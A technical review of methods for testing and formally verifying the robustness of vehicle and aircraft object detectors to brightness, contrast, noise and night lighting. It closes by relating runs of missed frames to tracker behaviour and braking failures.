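Airbus trained a prototype network to recognise objects near a taxiing aircraft. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies a 32-by-32-pixel grey image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and Elboher and colleagues tried to prove that changes to those images would not alter its classifications.

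Most verification tools expect a separate range for each input, with no way to state that all pixels must move together. Elboher and colleagues solve this by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer receives the original pixel values xᵢ and one extra input, b, and passes on

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b.

The engineer fixes each original pixel xᵢ at its actual value and lets the brightness change b range from −β to β. All the added weights are 1, so the same extended network works for every image. If the engineer also lets each xᵢ vary a little, the proof covers noise and brightness changes together.

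For contrast, the study moves each pixel towards or away from a fixed mean value μ:

x′ᵢ = μ + c · (xᵢ − μ).

With μ = 0, this is an ordinary gain. A layer can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights, so the engineer writes the image-dependent values xᵢ − μ into the extra layer's weights and leaves c as the only input. Each image therefore needs its own extended network, and noise can't vary at the same time as c.

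The results below use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 is about 26 of the 255 levels. The brightness and noise rows exclude 48 images whose analysis timed out.

| Change | Range | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | ±0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | ±0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | ±0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
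| Contrast | c from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | c from 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |

At ±0.1, brightness changes and noise can alter each pixel by the same amount, yet the classifier was provably stable for 1,073 images under brightness changes and only 14 under noise. This fits the earlier gradient calculation, in which most of the effects of a uniform shift cancelled. Successful brightness proofs were also faster, taking 70 to 84 seconds on average, compared with 315 seconds for noise of ±0.05.

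The brightness encoding has no saturation, which weakens the results for large ranges. In the earlier example of a pedestrian at 215 in front of a wall at 235, an offset of 40 produces 255 and 275 in the extended network, whereas a real 8-bit image would have 255 for both. A proof for the unclipped values therefore does not cover the saturated image. An engineer could repair this by passing each brightened pixel through

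1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x′ᵢ)),

which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The added ReLUs make the verification somewhat harder, but tools can already handle them.

Binary search is safe here because each proof covers a whole range, although it can miss a failure in an ordinary sweep. A proof for ±0.3 also covers ±0.1, and a counterexample within ±0.1 is also a counterexample for ±0.3. Elboher and colleagues used this rule to avoid about 60% of the runs.

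### Bounding the overlap with the true box

Unlike a classifier, a detector has to keep its box in the right place as well as keep the right class. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for checking the box, called IBP IoU or VerifIoU. An existing verification tool first calculates a range for each of the four box coordinates. VerifIoU then calculates the lowest overlap (intersection over union) with the true box that these ranges allow.

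Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the tool has shown that each edge of the predicted box stays within 4 pixels of the correct position. A simple interval calculation bounds the areas separately. The shared area is at least 32 × 92 = 2,944 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 48 × 108 = 5,184. The bound on the overlap is then

2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47,

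which is below the usual requirement of 0.5. But this combines the smallest shared area with the largest box, and no single box has both.

VerifIoU avoids the impossible combination. With the other three edges fixed, moving one edge away from its correct position never increases the overlap. The lowest overlap therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. Here the smallest box has the lowest overlap, 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74, so the proof succeeds.

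Cohen and colleagues tested two small networks. One has two convolutional layers and locates a handwritten digit on a black image of 90 by 90 pixels. The other has three convolutional layers and locates a runway in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. They used 40 images for each network, and the runway images were synthetic views of one airport in clear weather. The largest offsets were 0.002 for digits and 0.02 for runways.

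The study does not state its pixel scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, as is common for such networks, an offset of 0.02 is about five of the 255 levels and 0.002 is about half a level. By comparison, a gain of 1.10 raises a pixel at level 120 by 12 levels, more than twice the largest runway offset.

The table shows the share of boxes with a proven overlap of at least 0.5. Both columns use CROWN, which bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input and so keeps some of the link between pixels.

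| Network | Offset up to | In 8-bit levels | Simple overlap bound | VerifIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | 0.001 | 0.26 | 17.9% | 92.3% |
| Runways | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Runways | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Runways | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

With plain interval arithmetic instead of CROWN, neither overlap calculation could certify any boxes. The exact overlap calculation is worthwhile, but a third of the runway boxes could not be proved stable at two levels of brightening. Some of these may be stable but have bounds too loose to show it. For changes in contrast, the share of runway boxes proved stable fell from 82.5% at a setting of 0.01 to 38.1% at 0.03. These settings presumably mean changes of 1% and 3%, because multiplying an image by 0.01 would make it almost black.

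In one series of images from a landing approach, the method's guarantee was weakest when the aircraft was far from the runway. At that distance, with an offset of 0.002, it could guarantee an overlap of only 0.34. The network always outputs one box and has no confidence score, so these proofs rule out a misplaced box but not the failure in which a pedestrian's score drops below the threshold.

### Verification of larger detectors

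*ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar object detection, requires a chosen box to keep its class and a score above the threshold under any allowed noise. It describes verifying real detectors such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how verification tools performed on a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside. A case counts as proved if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above the threshold. This is close to what a safety assessor needs, since it doesn't matter which box detects the pedestrian. The best tool proved 66 of 72 cases and left six undecided.

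The verified network receives images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The Tesla camera in *PaniCar* delivers about 450 times as many. Shrinking its images to that size would reduce a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall to less than 2 pixels wide and about 5 tall. The network's training also included deliberately altered images, which probably made the proofs easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same cut-down detector, so this benchmark has not grown in a year.

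The difficulty of a proof depends on more than network size. In the 2026 competition, the best tool proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those cases let only a single pixel vary. All 39 cases in a YOLO benchmark with just two varying inputs were settled, 11 by proof and 28 by counterexample. For a network with 1.2 million inputs, the tools found counterexamples in all six cases. Each counterexample required only one bad input, so these results don't show that the tools could have completed a proof at that size.

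Another approach is to reduce the number of inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cuts the number about 600-fold for a network that turns camera images into control actions. A brightness offset reduces it further, to one, but the verification tool still has to compute bounds for every layer of the detector.

The tools that produce these proofs can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for a tool that ranked fourth, and one such error for the winner. An assessor who relies on a proof should have a second tool confirm it.

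### Running every possible brightness

For a uniform brightness change to a finished 8-bit image, an engineer can get a proof without analysing the network. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous range of brightness settings produces only a limited number of different images. If the detector finds the object in every one of them, no brightness change within the range removes it.

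Offsets from 0 to +60 produce at most 61 different images. Gains can produce more, because different pixel values round up at different gains. As the gain rises from 1.00 to 1.10, a pixel of 200 passes through 21 values and a pixel of 50 through 6. Adding up the changes for all possible pixel values gives at most about 3,000 different images, however large the image is. At 20 images per second, the detector can process all of them in two and a half minutes, whereas a sweep in steps of 0.02 would test only six.

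This method uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works for full-size networks with any activation function, and the result covers the detection threshold and duplicate removal. Cohen and colleagues left duplicate removal to future work, and the YOLO benchmark applies to the network's raw output, before that step. For the runway network, an offset range of 0 to 5 levels contains only six images if the image is brightened before it is resized.

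Testing every possible image stops being practical when pixels vary independently. If noise can raise or lower each pixel of a 32 by 32 image by one level, there are 3¹⁰²⁴ possible images, and only formal verification could cover them all. The same applies to most combinations of brightness and noise, such as those a camera produces at dusk.

Either kind of proof covers only the image and the changes in its specification. A proof about offsets doesn't cover motion blur, a moving shadow, an exposure that has not settled, or the next frame, in which the pedestrian has moved. Like passed sweeps, proofs on a test set support only a statistical claim about scenes outside it.

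Statistical methods are designed to cover images that nobody has checked. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies one to YOLOv11n, a small detector, without modifying it. The method uses labelled images to decide how many of the detector's boxes to keep so that they include about 90% of objects. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a similar analysis that treats the threshold and duplicate removal as part of the detector. Such a guarantee is an average over many objects and generally requires new images to resemble the labelled ones, so a rate calculated from daytime images may not hold at dusk.

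## Testing detectors on real night scenes and simulated low sun

Sweeps and proofs on edited photographs leave out the noise, blur, headlights and street lamps of a real night. Night recordings include them, but they usually differ from day recordings in more than light. The streets, the traffic and the distances to pedestrians may also differ. If a detector misses more pedestrians at night, the cause may be darkness, or the night images may contain more distant pedestrians. When light and distance change together, the comparison can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

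### Five detectors trained by day

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on 3,563 similar images and on ACDC, a set of driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. On the 487 night images, mAP (at an overlap of 0.5) was 50% lower than by day for Faster R-CNN, 53 to 58% lower for three YOLO versions and 63% lower for DETR. DETR scored only 0.28 by day, less than half the score of any YOLO version, so its result is weak evidence about transformer detectors in general.

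The results for YOLO11m, the best of the five by day, show where the loss came from.

| Class | Objects in the night set | Recall by day | Recall at night | Average precision by day | Average precision at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| People | 829 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Buses | 57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Trucks | 22 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

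mAP gives the four classes equal weight. Buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the objects in the night set, but they account for 73% of YOLO11m's fall in mAP. For cars and people alone, the fall is 27% instead of 54%. The truck figure is especially fragile, because a recall of 0.23 means that the detector found 5 trucks out of 22. Even if these were 22 separate trucks, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, and several images may show the same truck.

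The recall figures for people are more reliable and more worrying. YOLO11m missed 45% of people by day and 64% at night. The Ultralytics software for YOLO normally reports recall at the confidence threshold that best balances precision and recall on the test images, so the day and night figures may use different thresholds. A vehicle that kept its daytime threshold at night would probably miss even more people.

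Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores stayed reliable, using the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between a box's score and the share of boxes with similar scores that are correct. For YOLO11m it was 0.021 by day and 0.014 at night. These low values don't show whether the detector misses objects, because the calculation includes only the boxes it reports. For example, a detector that correctly reports one pedestrian with a score of 1.0 and misses nine others has a calibration error of zero.

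### Place and camera

Mahin and colleagues conclude that illumination is the main factor limiting these detectors. But their training images come from American roads and their night images from Switzerland. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded the Swiss images with a GoPro camera on a car, as they describe in *ACDC*. The night images therefore differed from the training images in country and camera as well as light.

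The fog images were taken in daytime but come from the same Swiss project and model of camera as the night images, so they partly check whether the new country and camera caused the losses at night. For people, YOLO11m's average precision was 10% lower in fog than on the American images, compared with 35% lower at night. For cars, it was 1% lower in fog and 22% lower at night. If the new country and camera were the main problem, the fog scores should have fallen much further. The check is imperfect because the fog images show other streets and only 238 people, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog but in front of it at night.

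The same check is less conclusive for buses. YOLO11m lost 78% of its average precision for buses at night, but it also lost 52% in daytime rain and 58% in daytime snow, so something other than darkness must make many of these buses hard to detect. Perhaps Swiss buses look too different from American ones.

Sakaridis and colleagues have already collected a better baseline. They drove every route again in clear daylight, with the camera in front of the windscreen as it was at night, and labelled 1,503 of the resulting images. Testing a detector on these Swiss daytime images would separate the effect of night from the effect of place and camera. For example, YOLO11m's recall for people fell by 19 points between American days and Swiss nights. If its recall were 0.50 on the Swiss daytime images, 5 of those points would come from the change in place and camera, and 14 from the change from day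 to night.

It also helps to compare day and night images from the same dataset. Taylor and colleagues did this with BDD100K, and their detector still missed more objects at night. So detection can get substantially worse at night without a change of dataset, although the streets and traffic in their day and night images also differed.

### Unfamiliar light and difficult light

Mahin and colleagues deliberately left night images out of the training set, so their result combines two effects. Night images contain less usable information, and the detectors had not been trained on any. Training on night images can reduce only the second effect.

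In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) measured that loss within BDD100K. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on five sets of 40,000 images with different shares of night images, and tested each version only on night images.

| Night images among the 40,000 | mAP at night |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% |
| 10,000 | 43.4% |
| 15,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 45.5% |

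Replacing an eighth of the daytime images with night images raised the detector's score by 10.1 points, out of a possible gain of 13.7. Software that converts daytime images to a night style also raised the score of the day-only set, to 37.9%. The converted images showed the same streets and objects as before, so this gain must come from the change in appearance.

The detector scored 30% lower when trained without night images than when trained on equal shares of day and night images. YOLO11m's score for cars and people fell by a similar amount, 27%, in the study by Mahin and colleagues, so unfamiliarity with night images could explain much of YOLO11m's fall. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ and Xu's score covers ten classes. Xu also reports no daytime scores, so the experiment can't show how much harder night remains than day for a detector trained on night images.

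Sakaridis and colleagues provide some evidence on this, though for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They tested one copy of a network called DeepLabv3+ trained on clear daytime streets, and separate copies each trained on one condition. They scored each copy by the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
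| Clear daytime streets | 45.7% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% |
| The same condition as the test | 68.7% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 59.2% |

With daytime training, the night score was 21 points below the average of the other three conditions. Training on the matching condition reduced this gap to 12 points, so unfamiliarity accounted for a little under half of the extra difficulty of night in this case. The copy trained at night scored 85% for cars but only 8% for trucks, while the other copies scored 62 to 69% for trucks. This is another reason not to draw conclusions about trucks from ACDC's night images.

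An assessor should therefore ask how many night images a detector was trained on before applying any published figure to it. The 36% recall for people is relevant to a shuttle whose detector was trained on daytime images and which is still on the road at dusk, outside its operational design domain. That figure is probably too low for a car whose detector was trained on night driving.

### Separating brightness from size and speed

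When the day and night images show different objects, an analyst can try to adjust for the differences. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* does this for 52,211 objects from recordings made by car between four in the morning and midnight. The ordinary-camera detector, YOLOv8x, had trained on drives from the same project, so unfamiliarity should matter less. The study fits a logistic regression:

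log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ · size + b₂ · speed + b₃ · brightness

Here p is the probability that the detector finds the object. Size is the area of the object's box, speed is its movement across the image, and brightness is the average grey level of the whole frame. The study takes the logarithm of each and measures it in standard deviations. Each coefficient describes the effect of one property among objects with the same values for the other two.

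The coefficients are at least 1.7 for size, −0.60 for speed and 0.30 for brightness. The effect of size matters when comparing day with night. If the pedestrians in a night set are half a standard deviation smaller than those in the day set, their size alone lowers the log-odds of detection by at least 0.85, nearly three times the effect of one standard deviation of brightness.

Light does matter. Among medium-size objects that barely moved, the detector found about 77% in well-lit frames and 43% in low light. With a brightness coefficient of 0.30, the two groups of frames would have to differ in brightness by about five standard deviations to cause such a drop.

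The regression probably understates the effect of light because the grey level comes from the finished image, after the camera has compensated for some of the darkness. The regression also counts motion blur from longer exposures in the dark as an effect of speed. In low light, the detector found only 19% of medium-size objects that moved more than 20 pixels per frame.

The effect of light is also far from linear. The same study artificially darkened six of the brighter recordings, with simulated noise and automatic gain. The detector kept 87% of its average precision at an eighth of the original light, but 36% at a sixty-fourth, because the gain had reached its limit. The real low-light frames had about a hundredth of the light of the well-lit ones. A single coefficient averages the effect of light across levels where the camera's gain can compensate and darker levels where it has reached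 its limit.

The measured effect of low light on detecting people depended on the measure used. Average precision for people was 23.0% in both low-light and well-lit frames, but at a fixed threshold of 0.3, the detector found 47% of people in well-lit frames and 38% in low light. It found 3% of the people in low light who covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. The people in the low-light frames may also have been closer or larger than those in the well-lit frames, which would make the effect of low light look smaller than it is.

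### Objects that nobody labelled

A missed pedestrian counts as a miss only if someone has labelled that pedestrian. An annotator who sees only the night image will overlook people hidden by the darkness, so the detector's failures to find them won't be counted. This inflates measured recall, most of all in the darkest images.

To avoid this, Sakaridis and colleagues gave their annotators the daytime image of the same place and the original video. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, annotators labeled dark scenes using signals from a second sensor, an event camera, so the labels did not depend on what the ordinary camera could see. Such labels are fairer but lower night scores. Part of the gap that Mahin and colleagues found may therefore come from ACDC's labels being stricter than BDD100K's.

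*ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of fixed wildlife cameras, shows that the effect can even reverse the result. Its detector performed worse by day than on all images together. By day, people could label distant wolves, especially when they looked through a series of pictures, and the detector missed many of these animals. At night, the camera's infrared lamp reached only 15 metres, so most of the wolves left to find were nearby. The set of labelled animals therefore differed between day and night, even with the same camera in the same place. A road test can avoid this by recording each object's distance, for example with a laser scanner, and comparing day and night only at equal distances.

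### Sun altitude in simulation

A simulator can move only the sun and keep the street, the vehicle and the objects the same. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, tested five detectors on camera images from a simulated car driving towards a stop sign at 48 km/h. The simulator, CARLA, placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, or 23 or 57 degrees above it. Fog, cloud, rain and the sun's compass direction also had three settings each, and the sign was either in full view or hidden to one of three extents, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

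Unlike in road recordings, each sun altitude in the full grid occurs equally often with each level of fog, so the average for one altitude doesn't include more fog than the average for another. In clear weather with the sun at 57 degrees, the mean confidence of the five detectors rose steadily as the car approached, exceeding 0.75 well before the car needed to brake. Of the five weather settings, fog and sun altitude had the largest effects. The scores of one detector, YOLOv8, varied most in the thickest fog with the sun at −10 degrees, and poor conditions did more harm at greater distances.

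A sun at −10 degrees is below the horizon, so this setting represents night. The next setting in the grid is 23 degrees, which skips the range in which the sun shines into a driver's eyes. One case that the study describes as severe sun glare also has the sun at −10 degrees. Later runs include a sun at 10 degrees, but only in combination with a partly hidden or altered sign and either thick fog or fog and heavy rain. None of the published results shows the effect of low sun alone.

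The simulation's code is public, so an engineer could fill this gap. The engineer would keep fog, cloud and rain at zero, leave the sign in full view, and vary the sun's height from 0 to 15 degrees in one-degree steps, with the sun in several compass directions. The engineer should also count misses directly, because the study's main measure of sensitivity is how much the scores vary, and the scores of a detector that misses the sign in every run don't vary.

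CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera produces no motion blur. Modelling the camera accurately matters as much as modelling the scenery. In *Analysis of Illumination Condition Effect on Vehicle Detection in Photo-Realistic Virtual World*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2017) changed the light in a virtual scene by a factor of 40,000 and found that two detectors could hardly detect cars in the strongest light. A real camera would have shortened its exposure, which might have prevented some of the misses.

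Yan and colleagues included such a camera when they simulated abrupt switches between day and night. With the average-brightness controller, the switch from dark to bright often saturated the image. After a switch from bright to dark, performance was about the same as in constant darkness. Testing only tunnel entrances could therefore miss the worst moment at the exit.

The rendered scenes in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* come closer to a test of low sun. A virtual camera with delayed automatic exposure leaves a construction tunnel, once in ordinary daylight and once with a low sun. The ordinary-camera detector's average precision was 13.7% in daylight and 18.5% with the low sun, so the low sun did not lower precision in this test. But the test used only one ten-second scene, and the detector did not recognise the rendered dump truck in any light. The effect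 of a low sun also depends on its position relative to the camera.

A second rendered scene, a sandy yard, gave a clearer result. Average precision was 10.4% by day and 11.1% at night under floodlights, but only 0.3% when the floodlights ran at a tenth of their power. The vehicles followed the same paths each time, so the difference between the two nights comes from the light. In a third scene, the detector scored zero even by day, so its zero at night can't be used to measure the effect of light.

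### Changing only the light

The same principle works outside a simulator. Each of the following designs keeps most of the scene constant, and each has a remaining weakness.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed camera, from afternoon until dark | Camera, place, distance, parked cars and dummies | Passing traffic, weather |
| Repeated drives along one route | Camera, route, parked cars and dummies | The car's exact position, traffic, weather |
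| Software that relights a recording | Every object and its movement | Errors in the relighting, missing noise or blur |
| Simulation | Everything except the light | Realism of the scene and the camera |

In one test, *PaniCar* used a phone in a fixed position to record a parked car from five metres away. The ten videos were taken 15 minutes apart as daylight faded to darkness, while a lux meter measured the light. A safety assessment using the same procedure would need dummy pedestrians in dark and pale clothes at 20, 40 and 60 metres. The dummies should stay in place all evening, with headlights on for part of each recording.

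Tests need to include the objects that matter, because darkness makes some objects easier to detect and others harder. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) tested a detector for the lamps of emergency vehicles at set distances. The detector was almost perfect up to 20 to 30 metres by day and 40 to 50 metres at night, because a lamp stands out against the dark, whereas a dark coat blends in.

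Repeated drives cover more places, but the car must be in nearly the same position each time. A position error of 3 metres, which is plausible for ordinary satellite positioning, changes the apparent height of a pedestrian 40 metres away by about 8%. An error of 0.15 metres changes it by 0.4%. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) achieved the smaller error in a test of roadside laser scanners by driving at 10 km/h and pairing each daytime frame with the night frame from the nearest position. The number of laser points on a vehicle typically differed by less than 4% between day and night, as one would expect, since a laser scanner supplies its own light.

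Testers could use this stability to check whether an object moved between drives. If the laser scanner records the object at the same distance on both drives but the camera's detector finds it only by day, a change in the object's position did not cause the miss. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* recommends recording the same route in the morning, at noon, at dusk and at night, with cones as fixed reference objects.

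Relighting software could provide many more pairs from existing recordings. *InvRGB+L* (2025) reconstructs the surfaces of a recorded street from camera and laser data, then renders the street at night with lamps that the user controls. The study used 100 such images to train a car detector. Before using relit images for testing, an engineer should relight a daytime recording to dusk and run the detector on both that and a real dusk recording of the same place. If the detector misses different objects in the two, the relit images are not a reliable substitute.

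Ready-made computer-generated pairs also exist. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, which contains the same simulated drives at sunset and under overcast skies. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) trains networks on ray-traced scenes that show the same content under different lighting.

Whichever design they choose, engineers should track individual objects in the analysis. For example, a car might pass each of 200 labelled pedestrian dummies on a route once by day and once at night.

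| | Found at night | Missed at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by day | 130 | 40 |
| Missed by day | 10 | 20 |

Recall fell from 85% (170/200) to 70% (140/200). The detector missed 40 (24%) of the 170 dummies it had found by day, and found 10 that it had missed by day. Only these 50 dummies, whose results differed, are evidence about the effect of light. If light had no effect, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 tests.

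The engineer should also drive the route twice in the same daylight. If 12 dummies change from found to missed between the two daytime drives, about 12 of the 40 night-time losses may have nothing to do with light. To see how many of the remaining losses come from unfamiliarity with night scenes, the engineer would test a second version of the detector, trained with more night images, on the same pairs. Each approach to a dummy should count once, however many frames it lasts.

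## From missed frames to a missed braking decision

A vehicle processes dozens of images as it approaches a pedestrian. Missing the pedestrian in one image rarely changes when the vehicle brakes, but a long run of misses can. The effect depends mostly on how many misses occur in a row, how far away the pedestrian is at the time, and how the vehicle's software compensates for the missing detections.

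### How a tracker bridges a gap

Between the detector and the planning software there is usually a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from frame to frame and estimates its speed. For every new frame, a typical tracker works as follows:

1. It predicts where each known object should now be, from the object's last position and speed.
2. It matches the detector's new boxes with these predictions, often by their overlap.
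3. It corrects the position and speed of every object that has a match. A box without a match starts a new track, which many trackers report only after several further detections.
4. It keeps an object without a match at its predicted position and counts the miss. When the number of consecutive misses reaches a limit, it deletes the object.

Suppose a vehicle with a camera that delivers 10 frames per second travels at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. If the detector misses the car in five frames in a row, the tracker still reports it, about 1.1 metres closer in each frame, and the vehicle can brake normally.

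Prediction works less well for a person whose movement changes. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb at 1.5 metres per second just as the misses begin, then 0.8 seconds later the tracker still places that person on the kerb, 1.2 metres from the true position, so nothing triggers the planning software to brake.

With a higher limit on misses, a tracker would bridge longer gaps, but it would also keep objects that have left the scene or never existed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. By the paper's measure, braking for it would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 metres per second.

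When a detector loses a real object, the car can brake late even after the detector finds the object again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in simulated highway driving, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds. The collisions happened because the software treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

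### Fourteen misses before a stopped car

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), which is mainly about a monitor for unreliable conditions, uses the example of a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. These numbers come from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which derives them for a laser-based detector running at 10 frames per second in a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h.

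The vehicle normally brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops 4 metres short of the car. From a speed v of 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h), it has to start braking at a distance of

v² / (2 · 2.01) + 4 = 34.7 metres.

In the worst case Salay and colleagues found, the tracker loses the car when the self-driving vehicle is 19.65 metres away and has slowed to 7.9 metres per second. The planning software no longer lists an obstacle, so the vehicle accelerates at 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 seconds it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second and is 15.5 metres from the car. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² needs 15.4 metres to stop it from that speed, so if the tracker misses the car for any longer, a collision is unavoidable. At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames.

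The total of 14 applies only to this design, which has a low emergency braking rate of 2.86 m/s². Kaul and colleagues use 10 m/s² as the physical limit. At 8 m/s², the allowable gap is about 0.9 seconds by the same calculation. If the vehicle kept its original brakes but held its speed instead of accelerating, the gap would have to last about 1.1 seconds.

The duration of a run of missed frames also depends on the frame rate. Nine frames last 0.9 seconds at 10 frames per second but only 0.25 seconds at 36, the rate of the Tesla camera in *PaniCar*. An assessor should therefore ask for the tracker's limit in seconds.

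In their safety calculation, Salvi and colleagues cautiously assume that every relevant miss leads to a crash. For a camera-based YOLOv5 detector, this gives a crash probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at 10 frames per second. This is a valid upper limit but far too high to distinguish a safe detector from a dangerous one. A more useful estimate requires the probability of a long run of misses.

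### Independent and persistent misses

Let m be the share of frames in which the detector misses an object, and q the probability that another miss follows a miss. The probability that the detector misses the object in n given frames in a row is

P = m · qⁿ⁻¹.

If the misses are independent, a miss doesn't make the next one more likely, so q equals m. With a miss rate of 30%, the probability of 14 misses in a row is then 0.3¹⁴, or about 5 in 100 million. If 95% of misses are followed by another miss, the probability is 0.3 · 0.95¹³, or about 15%, even though recall per frame is 70% in both cases.

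| Probability that another miss follows | Average run of misses | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (independent) | 1.4 frames | 5 in 100 million |
| 50% | 2 frames | 4 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1.6% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 7.6% |
| 95% | 20 frames | 15% |

These figures are for 14 particular frames, but an approach to the stopped car can last 55 frames, and a run of 14 misses could start at any of the first 42. This raises the probability of such a run to about 1.4 in a million if misses are independent, and to more than 40% for the most persistent misses in the table.

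How long misses persist can matter more than how often they occur. If a detector misses an object in only 5% of frames, but has a 95% chance of missing it again in the frame after a miss, it has a 2.6% chance of missing the object in 14 given frames in a row. That is more than 500,000 times the chance for a detector that misses 30% of frames independently, even though the first detector has much better recall per frame.

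Steady light tends to make misses persist. If a pedestrian in the shadow of a bridge has a confidence score of 0.45, and noise moves the score up or down by 0.02 between frames, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will miss that person in every frame. The next image, a tenth of a second later, shows the same person in the same shadow, so it provides little new information.

In their estimate, Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses among the 55 frames, consecutive or not, which is cautious because scattered misses may do no harm. For uncrowded scenes, where they put the miss rate at 6.7% at most, the estimated probability is about 1 in 87,000. But the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary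 car in unusual light.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time. Their simulation connects a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and hides the vehicle ahead from the planning software for random periods. An engineer can separately set the share of time the vehicle is visible and the average length of each period, up to 10 seconds. The gaps are artificial, but Piazzoni and colleagues name sun glare and shadows among the causes of errors that change over time.

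An engineer can estimate q from labelled video, but not from separate photographs, by counting how often a miss is followed by another miss. The count should be made separately for each kind of object and light, because an average can hide the worst cases. If a detector always finds the same seven pedestrians out of ten, its recall is 70%, but a tracker can't make up for the misses because the other three are never detected.

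The formula is also limited by its assumption that q stays constant. As the vehicle approaches, the pedestrian fills more of the image and the score usually rises, so a run of misses may end by itself, but it may not end early enough for the vehicle to brake.

### Emergency lights on a parked car

Flashing lamps can cause many short gaps in detection instead of one long one. In a 30-second recording for *PaniCar*, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds, then flashed until the end.

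The detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 with the emergency lights off, but with them on, the confidence of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN repeatedly fell below 0.4. A fourth detector, RetinaNet, showed similar fluctuations. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. This failure was non-adversarial because the lights were working as intended.

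The effect also occurred with cameras other than the Tesla one. SSD's confidence again fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in recordings from a driver-assistance camera from an unnamed car manufacturer, five dashboard cameras (HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing) and a Samsung phone.

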